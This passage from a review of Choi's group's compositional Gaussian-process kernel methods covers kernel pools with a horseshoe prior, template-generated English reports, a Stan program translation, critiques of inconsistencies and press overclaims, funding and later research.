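LKM's speed limits how many series it can handle. Tong and Choi applied it to 50 recordings of electrical activity in the brain, ten from each of five categories: seizures, two categories connected with locating a tumour, eyes closed, and eyes open. A kernel search on 50 series would have taken too long, so they fixed six kernels in advance (two SE, two PER and two SE × PER) and learned only Z. The two tumour categories had similar rows in Z. The seizure recordings used about as many components as the recordings with eyes open or closed, but showed no slow periodic pattern. Tong and Choi judged these similarities by eye and did not test whether the rows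 of Z could identify the category of a new recording.

### Replacing the search with a pool of kernels

Tong, Tran and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Compositional Sparse Gaussian Processes with a Shrinkage Prior*, dropped the search altogether. Their method starts with a pool of 24 kernels and learns a weight for each:

k(x, x′) = Σᵢ wᵢ² kᵢ(x, x′), with wᵢ = τλᵢ.

A horseshoe prior pushes most of the weights towards zero. The factor τ scales all the weights together, while λᵢ scales only the weight of kernel i. Both have half-Cauchy distributions, which put a lot of probability near zero but have very long tails. With the scale of 1 that Tong and colleagues use, λᵢ has about a 6% chance of being below 0.1 and the same chance of being above 10. The prior can therefore suppress most kernels without suppressing the few that the data strongly support.

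They tested the prior on 100 points generated from PER + SE × PER. With the prior, the weights peaked at SE × PER. Without it, the model also gave weight to SE kernels, which the true structure didn't contain. The prior also improved forecasts, cutting the RMSE from 1.22 to 0.36 on a data set about the resistance of sailing yachts.

The second part of the method uses a sparse GP to make large data sets manageable. A sparse GP summarises the function by its values at M inducing points, where M is much smaller than the number of data points N, and needs computation proportional to NM² instead of N³. For 38,070 hourly readings of electricity demand and 200 inducing points, this reduces the computation by a factor of about 36,000.

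An ordinary sparse GP uses a single set of inducing points to represent the sum of all the components, both fast and slow. Tong and colleagues instead give each kernel its own group of points. They prove that, for a sum of two kernels, the upper bound on the approximation error is no larger than for an ordinary sparse GP. This comparison favors their method, because it allows M points for each kernel but only M in total for the ordinary sparse GP.

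On the airline and carbon dioxide series, the new method took less than half an hour. Tong and colleagues report 10 to 12 hours for the searches by Duvenaud, Lloyd and their colleagues, and 2.5 to 4 hours for Kim and Teh's faster version. On the electricity data, the new method chose SE × PER + SE + SE with a period of 1.001 days, which matches the structure Lloyd had picked by hand for a forecasting competition. The test points there were a random 10% of the readings, so the model was filling gaps between known values, which is easier than forecasting.

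Tong and colleagues also used six data sets with several input variables to compare their method with a neural kernel network, which combines kernels in layers and is hard to interpret. Their method had a lower RMSE on four data sets, the same RMSE on one, and a higher RMSE on the concrete strength data (7.39 against 6.44). The network gave the test data a higher likelihood on five of the six, so its uncertainty estimates were generally better.

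The new method is faster but covers a much narrower range of structures. Each of the 24 kernels in its pool is SE, LIN or PER, or a product of two of them. Only nine such kernels are possible, so the pool includes duplicates with different starting parameters. It has no change windows, no products of three kernels and no noise that grows over time. On the airline data, the method found SE × PER, LIN and SE. This model lets the yearly cycle change gradually but, unlike ABCD's model, has nothing that makes the cycle grow.

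The weights are also harder to interpret than Z, whose entries are zeros and ones. Tong and Choi had made this argument against real-valued weights in 2019. The horseshoe prior makes most weights small but never exactly zero, so someone still has to decide which components are large enough to mention.

The 2021 method models one data set at a time, so it can't identify which series share a component. Tong's thesis presents this method and LKM in separate chapters. The experiment on brain recordings suggests a way to combine them, because LKM used a fixed pool of kernels there. A larger pool with a horseshoe prior might let LKM handle dozens of series without a search, but neither paper tests this.

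## Writing the report, and how the work was received

After choosing a kernel, the program describes it in English using templates, with a fixed phrase for each part of the kernel and dates and numbers from the fitted parameters. The published systems used only the series and their dates, a limit that some public descriptions of the work left out.

### From a kernel to sentences

The program multiplies out the kernel into a sum of products and writes a short passage about each one. Tong and Choi (2016) give the simplified form of these products in *Automatic Generation of Probabilistic Programming from Time Series Data*. Each product has a core, which is WN, C, SE, or one or more PER kernels with or without an SE. It may also include LIN factors, which change the core's amplitude over time, and sigmoids, which switch the core on and off. The core becomes the main phrase and the other factors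 qualify it, so the program describes SE × LIN as a smooth function with linearly increasing amplitude.

The phrases below come from text that Choi's group published in 2016 and 2019.

| Part of the kernel | Phrase | What the program fills in |
|---|---|---|
| SE | a smooth function | length scale |
| PER | periodic | period, and length scale within a cycle |
| WN | uncorrelated noise | nothing |
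| C | a constant | nothing |
| LIN on its own | a linear function | nothing |
| LIN as a multiplier | amplitude increases linearly | date at which the line crosses zero |
| Change window | this function applies from … until … | start and end dates |

In LKM, the 2019 model, gold, oil, NASDAQ and the dollar share a PER × LIN component. Tong and Choi print a report in which the program describes this component as periodic "but with varying amplitude", fills in the 1.4-year period and the April 2017 date, and gives 4.9 days as the typical length scale of the shape within each period.

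The length scale implies a curve very different from the seasonal pattern that most readers will probably associate with the word "periodic". The data are weekly. If 4.9 days means what it would for a smooth kernel, values one week apart have a correlation of only about 0.36, and values two weeks apart have almost none. The component would then be a jagged, nearly random run of weekly values that, under the model, recurs 1.4 years later. Readers could work this out from the numbers in the text, but only if they know the formula for a periodic kernel.

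### What a banker would learn

One reviewer of the 2016 paper wanted examples of the generated text and asked how CW(SE + CW(WN + SE, WN), C) would translate for a "bank person". The relational system had found this kernel for the four emerging-market currencies. Hwang, Tong and Choi replied with a translation, and ICML published both the review and the reply. In the table, 0 stands for a kernel that is zero everywhere. In each bracket, the first kernel applies outside the window and the second inside it, the reverse of the order in Tong and Choi's 2016 definition.

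| Component | Description | When it applies (2015) |
|---|---|---|
| CW(SE, 0) | a smooth function | until 6 June, and from 16 July |
| CW(0, C) | a constant | 6 June to 16 July |
| CW(CW(SE, 0), 0) | a smooth function | until 6 June, 16 July to 26 September, and from 9 October |
| CW(CW(WN, 0), 0) | uncorrelated noise | until 6 June, 16 July to 26 September, and from 9 October |
| CW(CW(0, WN), 0) | uncorrelated noise | 26 September to 9 October |
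| CW(CW(0, SE), 0) | a very smooth function | 26 September to 9 October |

The last row, which covers the two weeks a banker would care about most, doesn't follow from the kernel. The formula contains five base kernels and no multiplication, so it expands into five components, and only the noise component is confined to the autumn window. Either the printed formula is missing an SE or the translation has one too many.

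The text also says "until 6 June", but the currency data begin on 28 June 2015. The summer window marks only one change, on 16 July. Until then the shared kernel contains only a constant, so a banker who took the text literally would conclude that the exchange rate did not move for almost three weeks. In SRKL, each currency's private spectral mixture kernel can account for the movement in those weeks, but the translation has no sentence describing that kernel.

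The program could in principle also describe the private kernels. Another reviewer pointed out that the spectral mixture kernel is a special case of ABCD's grammar. Each wave in the mixture is an SE multiplied by a cosine, and PER turns into a cosine when its length scale is very long. But SRKL uses ten waves per series, so describing them would add ten sentences about approximately periodic functions to each currency's report, and few people would want to read them.

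The description of the noise is the biggest problem for a banker. The translation uses the same phrase, "uncorrelated noise", for the autumn window and the calmer months around it. If the noise was stronger in the autumn, the difference is in its variance σ², which the phrase for WN doesn't include. So the banker learns that something changed on 26 September and changed back on 9 October, but not whether the currency became more volatile, whether it rose or fell, or by how much. The full reports that Lloyd and colleagues designed would help with some of this, because they also include charts and each component's share of the variation.

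The translation also gives no cause. The researchers themselves made the link to the Federal Reserve and China, and the dates fit it only loosely. In their 2016 paper, Tong and Choi place the window "around mid September", but in the translation it opens on 26 September, more than a week later. The link is still possible, since markets can take time to react.

### Reports that compare series

The 2016 system writes a separate report for each series, even though it learns from all of them together. Someone who reads only the report on the rupiah can't tell which of its patterns the rand also has. LKM can provide this information because its table of zeros and ones records which series use each component.

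Tong and Choi use the table to generate two kinds of report. The overview groups the series by component, with sentences of the form "[these series] share [this description]". The pairwise report plots two series side by side and lists the components they share and those found in only one, each with its own description and plot. Four series produce six pairwise reports, but the 50 brain recordings would produce 1,225, so only the overview is practical for large collections.

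The plots show details that the sentences leave out. For example, they show that oil and the dollar moved in opposite directions, while the text lists their shared component under both names with one description. Many readers would take "share" to mean that the two rose and fell together.

Tong and Choi write that the reports give "an easy understanding for ones who do not have knowledge in finance". They didn't test this, and neither did Hwang and colleagues, whose experiments measured fit and forecasts. To support compositional kernels, Tong and Choi cite two studies by Eric Schulz and colleagues, from 2016 and 2017, as showing that people intuitively prefer compositional functions. David Duvenaud, who helped create ABCD, is a co-author of both. These studies of how people learn and judge functions support the choice of building blocks, because a pattern made of a trend and a cycle is probably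 easier to grasp than an arbitrary one. But someone can recognise a trend with a cycle on a chart without knowing what "a typical lengthscale of 2.7 weeks" means.

### A program instead of a report

The method in Tong and Choi's 2016 paper produces a different kind of output. It translates a kernel into a program in Stan, a language for statistical models. A Stan user writes a model in code, and the software draws random samples from it.

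1. Write each base kernel as a Stan function that returns a matrix of covariances.
2. Replace each sum of kernels with a sum of matrices, and each product with an entry-by-entry product.
3. Compute the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the future values, given the past ones.
4. Factor Σ into LLᵀ, draw a vector z of independent standard normal values, and return μ + Lz.

Step 4 outputs one possible future, and running it many times gives a range of futures. A user can then answer questions that a fixed report can't cover in advance. For example, to estimate the chance that the dollar will buy more than 14,000 rupiah in twelve days, the user could draw 1,000 futures and count how many end above that level. Tong and Choi planned a system that would answer such queries with an automatically written report, but their paper covers only the step from kernel to program.

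They tried the method on the airline series and on the rupiah, where they fitted the first 120 of 132 values and predicted the last 12. On both, the Stan program's forecasts looked similar to ABCD's, as they should, because the program uses the same kernel with the same parameters. The experiment therefore checks the translation but adds no evidence about the model.

Even the translation isn't quite consistent. Tong and Choi give the airline kernel as LIN + SE × PER × LIN + SE + WN × LIN, where the plain SE describes a deviation of constant size. The sample program in their appendix, whose parameters fit the airline data, multiplies everything by LIN, so the deviation grows over time. This example doesn't support their description of the method as a reliable one-to-one mapping.

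### What UNIST told the public

When Hwang, Tong and Choi presented their paper in June 2016, UNIST announced an AI that analyses share prices, house prices and exchange rates and writes reports automatically. Most of the announcement is accurate. It describes a system that works on numbers, and it uses the General Electric example from September 2001. It also suggests uses in finance, heavy industry, the military and nuclear power plants, where the system could judge whether a sensor was faulty, but the paper's experiments covered only shares, houses and currencies. The research received money from a government nuclear research programme, which may be why power plants feature so prominently.

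UNIST made much stronger claims in an article published after AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. According to the article, the automatic statistician learns about companies' technology, accidents and market conditions from news and other data, identifies why a share rose or fell, and picks shares that are likely to rise. UNIST added that investors would fail much less often, because an AI isn't swayed by emotion.

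None of this describes the system in the ICML paper, which takes dates and prices and doesn't read news or choose shares. Hwang and colleagues measured forecast errors, not investment returns, and a forecast with a smaller error can still lose money if it gets the direction wrong. The article is about research in progress, though, and may have merged two projects, since Choi and Taehoon Kim had published a separate paper in 2015, *Reading Documents for Bayesian Online Change Point Detection*. UNIST's shorter English version leaves out the part about news but keeps the claim that the system can predict the stock market.

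Choi's own comparison with AlphaGo, in a 2016 interview with UNIST, was more careful. He said that nobody fully understands what AlphaGo's networks have learned, whereas the automatic statistician can report what it has learned. This is true of ABCD and RKL, where every component has a short formula and a phrase to go with it. It is only partly true of SRKL, the most accurate of the three methods in the 2016 paper, because of its private kernels. In a November 2016 talk at KAIST, Choi presented the work as part of the automation of knowledge work. The abstract, in KAIST's seminar notice *Analysing Multiple Time Series with the Relational Automatic Statistician* (2016), cites a McKinsey forecast that such automation could affect $5–7 trillion worth of the labour market in 2025. It also repeats the paper's overstated phrase about finding "shared causes of changes".

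One reviewer expected the paper to attract a lot of attention from the financial industry. Hwang, Tong and Choi replied that the model and its reports "may not get immediate attention", though they thought automatic analysis of hidden changes could affect finance in the future.

### Adding reasons to predictions

In March 2018, Bloomberg journalist Choi Hwan-woong (2018) interviewed Jaesik Choi about AI in Korean finance. Jaesik Choi argued that people can't easily act on an unexplained prediction when a client's money or soldiers' lives depend on it, because someone has to take responsibility for the decision. He also said that forecasts based only on numbers have limits, and that researchers were adding text such as Twitter posts and quarterly reports. For instance, if a company explains in its report that weak results are temporary, a program could find the passage and adjust its forecast.

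The argument about responsibility is a good one, but a description of a kernel meets only part of the need. It shows which pattern the forecast extends into the future, so a fund manager who sees that a forecast depends on a 1.4-year cycle in three years of data can decide to ignore the forecast. It doesn't show why the pattern exists or whether it will last. Choi conceded in the same interview that AI copes badly when conditions change fundamentally, as when a war breaks out or a decades-long rise in bond prices ends, unless someone builds in information about that change. A change window can describe such a break only after it has happened.

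Ten days after the interview appeared, Choi applied for a Korean patent on a system that would supply causes as well. The abstract of Choi's patent *Artificial Intelligence System to Predict Changes and Explain Reasons in Time Series* (2020) describes four steps:

1. Generate a kernel that predicts changes in the series.
2. Describe the kernel with a fixed template.
3. Search material from the same period for information that could serve as a cause.
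4. Combine the description and the possible cause in a report.

Step 3 automates what Hwang, Tong and Choi had done by hand when they linked the autumn window to the Federal Reserve and China. It is also the step that could most easily mislead readers, because any two weeks of financial news contain many events that could plausibly move a currency. A search will therefore nearly always find a candidate, even when the change happened by chance. A fair test would mix real change windows with false ones at random dates and check whether the program finds equally convincing causes for both.

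It is safer to look for reasons that someone has already given. In 2023 Choi and several colleagues published *CR-COPEC*, a paper on learning the reasons for changes in corporate performance from companies' financial reports. A company's account of its results may be self-serving, but it is about the change in question, while news from the same week may be unrelated.

### Public money and an award

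The South Korean government made explainable AI part of a national strategy. In August 2017, UNIST announced that it would lead a project under Choi to develop AI systems that explain how they reach their decisions, with 15 billion won from the government over up to five years. R&D World (2017) reprinted the announcement that month as *UNIST Embarks on Developing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence*. Korea Biomedical Review reported the funding as $13.7 million and the end date as 2021. The partners were KAIST, Korea University, Yonsei University's Severance Hospital and the company AItrics. The city of Ulsan promised another 400 million won, partly in the hope that better forecasts of raw material prices would help local firms such as Hyundai Heavy Industries.

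The project covered medicine as well as finance, so only part of the money can have gone to time series. But it helped fund LKM, and it hosts the code for the 2016 system in a repository named *Automatic-Stock-Report*. Hwang and colleagues released the code under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use and modify it, including commercially. More than half of the code is in MATLAB, a paid product, so it is less convenient for researchers who work in Python.

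In April 2019 South Korea's prime minister commended Choi for developing and spreading the relational automatic statistician and smart blast furnace technology, according to Choi's *Curriculum Vitae* (2020, since updated). The award is a sign of official interest but weak evidence that industry was using the kernel system. Choi's lab at KAIST, the Statistical Artificial Intelligence Lab, describes the industrial part in *Prof. Choi receives prime minister's commendation (award)* as an application of deep learning models for time series. The steelmaker POSCO had already given Choi a plaque in 2017 for using deep learning to predict the temperature of molten iron. The blast furnace work therefore seems to have relied on neural networks, not compositional kernels.

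### Later research

Outside Choi's group, Nguyen and Raff built directly on RKL in 2019 by adding clustering to it. Other researchers developed automatic kernel search in different directions. Tong and Choi's 2019 paper discusses work by Feras Saad and colleagues, who treat the search as a problem of writing a program, much as the Stan paper treats its output. Tong and Choi object that this method handles only one series at a time. They also discuss the neural kernel network of Shengyang Sun and colleagues, which they consider harder to interpret.

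Choi's group has since moved towards neural networks. Choi's CV lists publications up to 2025, and the last one on compositional kernels is the 2021 paper that replaced the search with a fixed pool. In 2023, Tong and Choi worked with others on a transformer for hedging financial risk. In 2025, Artyom Stitsyuk and Choi published *xPatch*, a forecasting method that splits a series into a trend and a seasonal part. This split resembles ABCD's first step on the airline data, but *xPatch* fixes the two parts in advance instead of discovering them as ABCD does.
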